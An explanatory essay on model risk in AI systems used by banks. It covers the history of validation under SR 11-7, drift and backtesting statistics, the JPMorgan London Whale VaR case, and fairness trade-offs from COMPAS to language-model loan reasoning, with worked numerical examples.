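# Model risk in AI systems: validation, bias, explainability, human oversight and hallucination

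## What model risk means and why its parts differ

Model risk is the potential for harm from relying on a model that is wrong, misused or misunderstood. The term developed in banking. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value their assets and work out how much capital they need, so one mistake in a formula can lead to thousands of bad decisions before anyone notices. The same concern now extends to AI systems that write text, whose failures are more varied and harder to measure.

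The classic definition of model risk comes from two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has an input component that brings in data and assumptions, a processing component that produces the estimates, and a reporting component that turns them into something a business can use. The guidance defines model risk as the harm that may follow when a bank bases decisions on "incorrect or misused model outputs".

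That wording covers two different sources of trouble. The first is a flawed model, whose developers may have picked a poor theory, an unrepresentative sample or faulty code, or which may be fed bad data. Checking the mathematics will find only this kind of fault, and not the second, which is using a sound model for the wrong purpose. A bank might build a credit score on salaried workers and then apply it to farmers whose income arrives once a year. The regulators noted that banks do this deliberately, when they carry a model over to a new product or market, and unintentionally, when customers or market conditions change and nobody revisits the model. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds misunderstanding of a model's limits to this second source.

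The 2011 definition requires a model's output to be a number, so it does not fit a chatbot's reply. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners that has since been withdrawn, acknowledged that AI outputs are not always quantitative and advised banks to match their controls to the risk of the job the AI does, whatever label they give it. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 and uses a wider definition, which covers methods, including AI, that process input data to generate results. OSFI deliberately kept the definition broad after firms asked for a narrower one. US regulators, by contrast, left generative AI out of their revised guidance in April 2026. In the wider sense, which suits AI better, a model is any method that turns input data into an estimate, a score, a decision or text.

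### A bank assistant

A hypothetical bank uses one AI assistant for two jobs. The assistant uses the bank's policy documents to answer customers' questions about fees, accounts and repayments. It also drafts loan decisions with written reasons, using the applicant's paperwork and an estimated chance of default from a separate credit-scoring model. A loan officer then signs, changes or rejects each draft.

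The invented bank's arrangement is realistic. TD, a Canadian bank, has used an AI agent for mortgage applications since January 2026, according to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. The agent extracts details from identity documents, account statements and proof of income, looks for inconsistencies and writes a summary. A human credit adjudicator then makes the decision. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 74% had AI customer support at the pilot stage or beyond, and 54% had AI in credit-risk modelling.

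The assistant writes its replies using a language model. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again until the reply is complete. After "The early repayment fee is", the token "2" might get a probability of 60% and "1" a probability of 25%. These figures describe how likely each continuation is as text, which is not quite the same as how likely the fee is to be 2%. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which developers adjusted first to make the model predict huge quantities of text and then to make it give answers that people or automatic checks rated well.

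A bank can make a correct answer more likely by placing the relevant policy document in the text that the model reads, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for banks by seven Wells Fargo staff, notes that this randomness can prevent a validator from reproducing an output exactly. The bank can switch off the randomness by always taking the most likely token, though a small rewording of the question may still change the answer.

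### Inherent risk, materiality and the life cycle

Some of the assistant's risk comes from the model itself. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 calls this inherent risk, which depends on the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality is separate and describes how much depends on the output. It combines exposure, which a bank can often measure (by the size of the loan portfolio, for example), with purpose, the kind of decision the model supports. The same language model can therefore deserve light checking when it gives opening hours, where an error wastes a customer's trip, and strict checking when it reads salaries, where an error may mean that a family loses a house.

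The terminology varies. OSFI counts materiality as part of inherent risk, which it distinguishes from residual risk, the risk that remains after testing, monitoring and other controls. It wants the inherent rating, not the residual one, to determine how strictly a bank checks a model. That seems right, since a bank could otherwise cite its controls as a reason to stop checking whether they work.

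An error in one model can also affect another. The assistant's drafts depend on the credit score, so an error in the score passes into every draft. An officer who sees that the two outputs agree may then mistake the draft for independent confirmation of the score. The 2011 guidance therefore called for banks to look at model risk in aggregate as well as model by model.

All of this changes over a model's life. OSFI divides the life cycle into design, review, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, and notes that the stages need not come in that order. For the assistant, design means writing down its purpose, choosing a language model and gathering the policy documents. Review, or validation, is a check by people with some independence from the builders. At deployment, staff confirm that the assistant behaves as it did in testing once it is connected to live systems. Monitoring is meant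 to detect drift, which is a change after release in the data, the users or the model itself that makes earlier test results out of date. Changes to the model are a real concern when the bank buys it from a vendor, because the vendor can issue a new version, and a material change sends the assistant back to review. Decommissioning also needs care because another system may still depend on the old model's output, and the bank may want to keep the old model as a fallback. In its 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve asked banks to list recently retired models in their inventories along with those in use.

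### Error rates, calibration and the test set

Suppose the bank tests its credit-scoring model on 1,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows. The model flags the applications it rates as risky. In what follows, a "positive" means a flag, which is bad news for the applicant.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as risky | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
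| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model flags (90 of 900, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it misses (20 of 100, or 20%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 170, or 47%), so more than half of the people flagged would have repaid. Overall accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a model would score if it never flagged anybody. The same calculations apply to any yes-or-no check, including a tool that flags false statements in a chatbot's answers.

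If a bank flags loan applications at a lower level of estimated risk, it misses fewer defaulters but turns away more people who would have repaid. Calculation can't determine the right level, because the two errors hurt different people.

Calibration is how closely the probability estimates behind the flags match actual outcomes. If the model gives 200 applicants a 10% chance of default each, about 20 of them should default. If 40 do, the model is badly calibrated, even if it ranks applicants in the right order. The OCC's handbook distinguished calibration, which it called predictive power, from ranking, which it called discriminatory power. A model can have one without much of the other. Halving every estimate, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged but halves the number of defaults the bank expects. For a language model, calibration means that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90%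 confidence are correct.

All these figures come from a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that the developers kept out of the model's training. Real use differs from the test set. If the bank launches in a good year, when only 20 of every 1,000 applicants would default, the model will flag 16 defaulters and 98 good borrowers, and precision will fall from 47% to 14% even though both error rates stay the same. The test set also contains only people the bank once lent money to, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Customers also type messier questions than a test writer composes. They leave out facts, mix two problems together, or ask about a product that the bank launched last week.

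### How one concern can fail while the others pass

Model risk in AI systems has several parts, and a good test result does not settle all of them. Each part calls for different evidence, and failures in each harm different people. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list explainability, hallucination, fairness and use beyond the approved purpose as separate risks. People in finance also rate risks separately. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 70% of financial firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a top risk and 55% named loss of human oversight, while 56% of regulators named opacity. These figures reflect opinions about risk, not counts of harm.

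| Concern | Question asked | Evidence needed | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Does the assistant work for this use, and where does it fail? | Independent tests on realistic cases; later, a comparison with how the loans turned out | A borrower wrongly refused, or lent more than they can repay; the bank itself |
| Bias | Do errors or refusals fall more heavily on one group? | Error rates for each group; pairs of applications that differ in one trait | Applicants in the group that fares worse |
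| Explainability | Can people learn why this application failed? | Tests of whether the stated reasons really drove the output | A refused applicant who cannot fix or dispute anything |
| Human oversight | Does the officer catch bad drafts? | The share of known errors that officers catch; time spent per file | An applicant whose faulty draft went through |
| Hallucination | Is each statement true and supported? | A check of each claim against the bank's documents | A customer who acts on a false answer |
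| Reliability | Does the result hold up when the question comes again? | Repeated runs, rewordings and changed conditions | A customer who happened to get the odd answer |

First, a model can be accurate overall and still be biased. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 borrowers in the test belong to group A and 200 to group B, with a 10% default rate in each. The 90 false alarms could easily split as 54 in A and 36 in B. The model would then wrongly flag 7.5% of A's good borrowers and 20% of B's. The overall rate of 10% hides this difference because A is much larger, so the validation report would be correct but miss the problem.

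Even if the model is corrected so that both groups have equal error rates, an applicant may still get a refusal that nobody can explain, because a model with billions of internal numbers offers no obvious place to look for a reason. The reasons can also differ even when the decisions are similar. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open language models real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each application appeared twice with the same finances, once with the details of its own neighbourhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and once with those of a mostly white area of similar relative income. One model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions almost equally often. But where it refused both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic area of New York, it gave the unhelpful reason "Other" 51% of the time for the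 original and 8% for the version with the white neighbourhood.

The test shows that fair-looking decisions can come with unequal reasons, but not how often that happens at actual banks. The applications lacked credit scores and other facts that an underwriter would see, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The test also did not include the larger commercial models that a lender would be more likely to buy.

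A clear explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant reads a two-week pay slip for $5,000, multiplies by 26 and reports an annual income of $130,000, showing each step. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the assistant reached the figure. But the figure is wrong because $3,000 of that pay was a one-off bonus, and the true salary is $52,000. A reason can also be specific and readable but unfounded. Agarwal and colleagues found that a finance-trained model cited credit history in roughly half of its refusals for some groups of applications, although the applications contained no credit history.

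Last, even if the assistant passes every test, a tired officer may miss its errors. Suppose 5 in every 100 drafts contain a serious error. An officer who catches four of them lowers the rate to 1 in 100, while one who signs everything leaves it at 5 in 100. The assistant's test scores are the same in both cases. Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University's business school, otherwise liked TD's system but told American Banker that people who check AI output can get bored and stop checking carefully. Better models may well make this worse, since an officer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 drafts has less reason to read the next one closely.

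## Validation in banking, 2000 to 2015

Regulators made validation a formal duty before they took up the other concerns, because bad models had already cost banks money. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin to national banks, described several cases in which managers had relied on wrong prices or risk estimates, or had read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their bank's profits and reputation. It said that in many more cases only luck had prevented a large loss.

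The OCC asked banks to have someone independent review each model's logic, to compare the model with others, and to compare its predictions with what later happened. It wanted banks to check the data, calculations and reports separately, since a correct formula still gives useless results if the data is wrong. Banks also had to keep a catalogue of their models.

In the bulletin, the OCC suggested that a second person build the same model from scratch when the model is a simple spreadsheet, because two people working separately are unlikely to make identical mistakes. It said that a vendor's software needs checking even if it has "met the market test", and that banks which did check such software often found material errors. It warned that a modest change to one assumption, such as how much interest rates will vary, could hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit, and that senior managers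 would generally not see the change.

Over the following years, banks that had used scores to screen applicants began also using them to measure the risk of whole portfolios and, in some cases, to set capital. The OCC (2006) therefore held a workshop on validating credit-rating and scoring models. Opening remarks at an OCC workshop described part of a validator's job as watching for "evidence that contradicts the model", which is more demanding than confirming that a model runs.

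In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC replaced the bulletin with the joint guidance that contains the classic definition of model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. It covered how banks build, use and govern models as well as how they validate them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC (2026), and it remained the standard until the agencies replaced it in April 2026.

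### Effective challenge, the inventory and the yearly review

The central idea of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has little incentive to question a model that approves more of them. Competence means knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Influence is the hardest of the three to judge from an organisation chart, and the regulators suggested checking whether the bank has actually changed models, or their use, as a result of validation.

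Developers may do some of the testing, provided that someone independent reviews it critically and does further work. Users can also challenge a model, but the regulators were wary of relying on them because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a trader will complain about a model that overstates the risk of a position, since that limits what the trader can buy, but has little reason to complain about one that understates it.

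The guidance also called for a firm-wide model inventory that records each model's purpose, restrictions on its use, its inputs (including other models), the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. A bank that finds an error in its credit score can use the inventory to look up every other model that uses the score.

At least once a year, the bank should review each model to see whether it still works as intended and whether the existing checks are enough. The review may simply confirm earlier work. A full validation is more extensive, and the regulators thought banks should generally repeat it at a fixed interval. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should tightly restrict its use, until the deficiencies are fixed.

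### Conceptual soundness

Validation under SR 11-7 has three elements. The first is to evaluate, starting before release, whether the model is conceptually sound, meaning that its design makes sense for its purpose. For the invented bank's credit-scoring model, the validator reads the developers' documents and checks the theory, the choice of variables and the main assumptions. The validator also checks whether the past loans used to build the model resemble the loans the bank plans to make, and compares the design with alternatives.

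The validator next performs a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and observing the output. If an applicant's income rises by 1%, the estimated chance of default should barely change. A jump from 5% to 20% would suggest that the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose unintended interactions, and testing extreme values shows where the model stops giving sensible answers. The regulators wanted managers to have a plan for using the results, such as limiting the model to the range in which it works.

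Vendor models are harder to validate because the vendor may not let the bank see the code. The regulators said that the bank may then have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models, and that it should track the model's performance on its own customers.

### Ongoing monitoring and the population stability index

Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and complete, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the bank is using the model only for purposes someone has validated. They also compare its results with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data. Staff should investigate any disagreement, but it doesn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. Agreement gives some reassurance, though both may contain the same error.

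Overrides, in which a loan officer ignores, alters or reverses the model's output, are another useful signal. If officers override the model often, or if their overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision.

SR 11-7 prescribes no statistic for detecting a change in customers. Lenders commonly use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band when developers built the model with the share now. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results:

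PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose half of the applicants originally scored below 650 and half scored 650 or more, and that 70% now score below 650.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Change | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 650 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.336 | 0.067 |
| 650 or more | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
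| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.169 |

The index is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift, so 0.17 would prompt a closer look. These cut-offs don't account for sample size. A 70/30 split could easily occur by chance among 20 applicants, but among 20,000 it would be a real change. Dividing the same applicants into finer bands can also raise the index, but never lower it.

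A bank can calculate the index in the first week, long before any new loan has had time to default. But the index would also be 0.17 if the applicants had shifted towards high scores, so a lender can't use it to tell whether applicants have become riskier. And if a recession doubled the default rate at every score while the mix of scores stayed the same, the index would be zero.

### Outcomes analysis and backtesting

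Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form is backtesting, which uses data from a period that was not used to build the model and that matches the model's time horizon. A forecast of the next day's losses can be checked daily, but an estimate of default within a year takes a year to check. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to use early-warning measures during such a wait (missed first payments would be one), but not as a replacement for the full test. They also did not accept good results on held-back development data as a substitute for backtesting.

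A one-day 99% value-at-risk (VaR) of $10 million means that, according to the model, the portfolio should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should have an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions.

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, sorts the number of exceptions into three zones: green for up to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. A bank with five or more generally has to hold more capital against its trading. The table shows the chance of landing in each zone for a correct model and for one that understates risk enough to produce exceptions on 2% of days, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent.

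| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3% |

A red result is therefore strong evidence against a model, since a correct one would produce it about once in 4,000 years of testing. A green result is much weaker evidence for a model, because the faulty model, with twice as many exceptions as it should have, still has a 44% chance of a green result in any one year.

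Supervisors still use the count of exceptions. In the second quarter of 2025 JPMorgan had its sixth exception in nine months, which raised its capital multiplier for the first time in three years. On the quarter's two exception days its losses exceeded the forecast by up to 50%, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net. The count does not measure the size of these overshoots. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR* linked the quarter's exceptions to the market turmoil that followed new US tariffs in April, and reported that large US banks together had their highest number since 2021. When several banks have exceptions at once, a sudden change in the market is a more likely explanation than separate coding errors. Such exceptions still show a weakness in the models,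 which estimate tomorrow's risk from a calmer past. In SR 11-7, supervisors therefore asked banks to check whether exceptions cluster in time and to test other points on the loss distribution.

### JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss

The guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan approved a VaR model that helped its traders build up a loss of billions of dollars. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the case, summarised it in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was betting from London on the creditworthiness of companies. The face value of its bets tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and they became known as the "whale trades" because of their size. By December the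 loss had passed $6.2 billion, about three times what the portfolio had earned in its first five years.

In mid-2011 a senior manager in the office, Javier Martin-Artajo, asked its lead quantitative analyst, Patrick Hagan, for new VaR models that would give lower figures. Hagan told investigators that he built the version used for daily risk management and public filings in two months, under pressure. In January 2012 the office broke its own VaR limit and, for four days in a row, the limit for the entire bank. It hurried the new model through approval rather than sell positions to get back under the limit, and told colleagues to expect a 44% drop in VaR. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which validated the bank's models, approved the new one while questions about its operation were still open. On its first day the model halved the portfolio's VaR, which left room for the traders to buy billions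 of dollars more of the same kind of contract.

The office had some reason to complain about the old model. Hagan said that losses should have exceeded the old VaR figure on at least 5 days in 100, but that the bank hadn't had one such day in the previous year. With a correct model, there would have been 12 or 13, and if the days were independent, the chance of none would be about three in a million. So the old model was probably too cautious for that year. But this didn't show that half the figure was right, or that a quiet year was a good guide to a portfolio that was tripling in size.

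The new model also contained plain mistakes. Staff made errors entering trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and repeated corrections to the formulas caused further problems. One formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate moves from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average (105) but only 4.8% of the sum (210), so the error made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

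JPMorgan first reported its Chief Investment Office's VaR for early 2012 as $67 million and later restated it as $129 million using the old method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. For the same quarter of 2011, both methods had given $60 million. A validator who compared the two models only on the 2011 figures could have concluded that they agreed.

Even the old VaR model gave little idea of how large a daily loss could be. According to Levin's letter, the portfolio lost $415 million on one day and $570 million on another. VaR estimates how often losses will pass a threshold, not how far past it they will go, and the OCC had warned in 2000 that managers often mistake such a figure for the worst case. A different JPMorgan model, which estimated losses over a year of severe market stress, gave a figure of $6.3 billion at the end of February. A senior risk manager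 called it "garbage". The figure was close to the final loss, but one match can't validate a model of rare events, so Levin goes too far in treating it as proof of the model's accuracy. Still, the figure was a reason to stop and investigate, and it came before the large purchases of late March.

Standard checks could have caught much of this. Rebuilding the spreadsheet independently, a check the OCC had recommended in 2000, would probably have exposed the faulty formula. SR 11-7 identified spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk. It also described running an old and a revised model side by side and comparing both with actual results before switching. Senate staff later charted the two VaR models and found that the old one had measured the risk much more accurately. A request for a new model also deserves suspicion when it comes from an office that has just broken its limit, regardless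 of the mathematics.

The bigger problem was that the validators had little power. When the OCC examined the bank afterwards, it found 40 VaR models in use that the Model Review Group had disapproved. Another had run for several years without the required approval because its developers never supplied the documents the reviewers had asked for, and the reviewers hadn't taken it to senior management. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs quotes the OCC's conclusion that the group was "not currently able to provide effective challenge". JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012 and brought in a third one in September, which lowered VaR by about 20%. Levin noted that regulators had not objected to any of these changes at the time.

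### Four assumptions of classical validation

The methods in SR 11-7 work best under four assumptions, most of which the regulators built into their definitions and procedures. One is that the model has a fixed purpose. The Federal Reserve wanted development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, and a validator needs one to choose test cases and decide how much error is acceptable. A validator can judge whether a model is good enough at estimating default on car loans, but not whether it is valid in general.

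The output also has to be a number, as the 2011 definition of a model required. This lets an analyst subtract a forecast from a result, count exceptions or measure how far an estimate moves when an input changes by 1%.

Backtesting also assumes that the bank will eventually learn the actual outcome. Trading losses are known the next day and loan defaults within a few years. When data were too scarce for a proper backtest, the guidance called for paying more attention to the model's limitations and telling senior managers about them, which is a weaker safeguard than testing the model against outcomes.

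The last assumption is that a model changes only when its owner changes it. Banks were expected to let only approved people change the code and to log every change. Without these controls, a yearly review would be of little use because the model could change afterward.

JPMorgan's VaR model fitted these assumptions fairly well. It had a defined purpose, produced a dollar figure that the bank could compare with each day's losses, and changed when the bank decided to change it. Validation failed because the bank didn't apply the method properly or listen to its validators. A general-purpose language model that a bank rents from a vendor can break all four assumptions, so even a validator with authority may have no suitable test.

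## Bias, from criminal-risk scores in 2016 to language models in 2026

A bank can backtest a model carefully and still miss bias, a systematic difference between groups in the model's errors, decisions or treatment. US courts had heard cases about biased hiring tests since the 1970s, but the public argument about how to measure bias in a predictive model began in 2016, with risk scores for criminal defendants.

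### COMPAS and two meanings of a fair score

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, uses a questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Judges in Broward County, Florida, mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. The table below uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts defendants who scored above 4 as flagged.

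| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row. Flagged defendants in either group had roughly the same chance of a new arrest, so a judge had no reason to read a flag differently depending on the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the judges who use the product, and that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal would see it very differently.

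Both sides had calculated correctly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset. The mistake raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36% to 45% and affected precision, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which the accusation was based.

The two sides used different definitions of fairness. ProPublica's was close to equalised odds, which requires the groups to have the same false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe's was predictive parity, which requires flags to have the same precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), in each group. A simpler definition, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity and failed the other two.

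### Why the definitions conflict

COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short piece of algebra. Take N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. This share is the base rate. The model correctly flags all of them except the false negatives, which makes N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so each one comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

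FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that precision is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in both groups, but that the base rate is 50% in one and 40% in the other. For 1,000 people in each group:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| All flags | 500 | 400 |
| False flags | 200 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
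| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The calculation does not depend on how the model works. If two groups have different base rates and the model produces some false positives, they cannot have equal precision, equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates all at once.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have equal averages across groups for both future reoffenders and non-reoffenders. They added that the conflict applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing the software with a judge does not remove it.

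Even a model that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity, because it would flag 500 people in the first group above and 400 in the second. To flag 450 in each, it would have to miss 50 people in the first group who will reoffend and wrongly flag 50 in the second who won't. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a proof that when base rates differ, any model with demographic parity must make large errors in at least one group.

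### What the impossibility results leave open

These theorems rule out exact equality on several measures at once, which few regulators would ask for. They don't show that fairness is hopeless or that every gap in a model's errors is mathematically necessary, as people sometimes assume. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if an organisation tolerates small differences, many models can come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and precision together, even when base rates differ moderately.

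The example above shows how this works and the harm it can do. Suppose the model starts flagging more people in the lower-rate group, so that it correctly flags 260 of the 400 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 210 of the 600 who won't. That group now has a false positive rate of 35%, a false negative rate of 35% and a precision of 55%. The other group's figures are still 40%, 40% and 60%, so every gap is five points or less. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would record an improvement, even though the model now wrongly flags 50 more people in one group and nobody in the other group is better off.

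An organisation can also choose which measure to give up, and the choice should depend on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, Chouldechova's formula implies that Black defendants in Broward County who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than comparable white defendants. She thought giving up equal precision would be better in some such cases. Equalising false positive rates while keeping equal precision would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. If a flag brings tutoring or drug treatment, a false negative is the more serious error.

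Base rates can also change when people respond to a decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that, when they do, a rule can exist that has both equal error rates and equal precision across groups. Using this result would require knowing how people will respond, which a court or lender rarely does. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, so a report that a model "passed the fairness tests" should list the tests.

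### Health costs as a proxy for need

All of these measures assume that the data record the right outcome. The COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the base rates are misleading.

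The best-known example of a model predicting the wrong outcome comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted each patient's medical costs, and the hospitals treated high costs as a sign of high need. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 18% to 47%.

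The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white ones. A validator who compared predicted with actual costs, as outcomes analysis requires, would have found nothing wrong. The bias came from the choice to predict cost, and it fell by 84% when the researchers had the model predict a measure that combined health with cost. A bank can make the same mistake by training a model on its officers' past approvals instead of on repayment.

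### The four-fifths test and less discriminatory alternatives

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote the concept into employment law in 1991.

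US agencies adopted the four-fifths test for hiring in 1978. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate, the test counts this as evidence of adverse impact (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*). For example, an employer that interviews 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants fails the test, because the ratio is 75%.

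The test is crude because it does not account for sample size, and its result can depend on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 92% and passes, although it refuses the second group five times as often. The test is also only an employment guideline, and the federal law on lending discrimination does not adopt it.

An employer whose practice fails the test can still defend it by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its purpose. Careful lenders and employers therefore look for such alternatives in advance. They train many versions of a model with different variables and settings, then compare the accuracy and disparity of each.

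The search can help because models with similar accuracy often make different mistakes. On data about US law students, Narla applied the same correction to three kinds of model that predict who will pass the bar exam. It removed at least 96% of the racial gap in predicted pass rates from all three, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in one, 15 in another and only 1 in the third, a random forest. A developer who tried only the first would have concluded that fairness required a large loss of accuracy. But when Narla asked for equal error rates instead, the random forest's gap fell by only 10%, while the other two models' gaps fell by about 90% or more.

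### Correcting a model before, during and after training

Developers can correct the data before training, for example by giving more weight to successful borrowers from a group with few of them in the records. During training, they can add a penalty for disparity. In one version, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalizes the first model when the prediction is right. After training, they can set a different cutoff for each group. Only this last method works on a vendor's model that the bank cannot retrain.

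Separate cutoffs are also the riskiest choice under US law, because two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. The 1991 Civil Rights Act bars employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, and federal lending law bars lenders from considering race in credit decisions. Corrections made before or during training are easier to defend because they need group data only during development, but an opponent could still argue that the developer chose the model for its racial results.

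Narla's results also show why a good ratio can be misleading. One model of loan defaults flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Setting a separate cutoff for each income group brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity. But the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every group, up from under 4%, when only 20% had defaulted. Some of that increase may come from a change in how the software chose its cutoffs, since Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness rule. Either way, a lender that used the corrected model would refuse far more poor borrowers than before.

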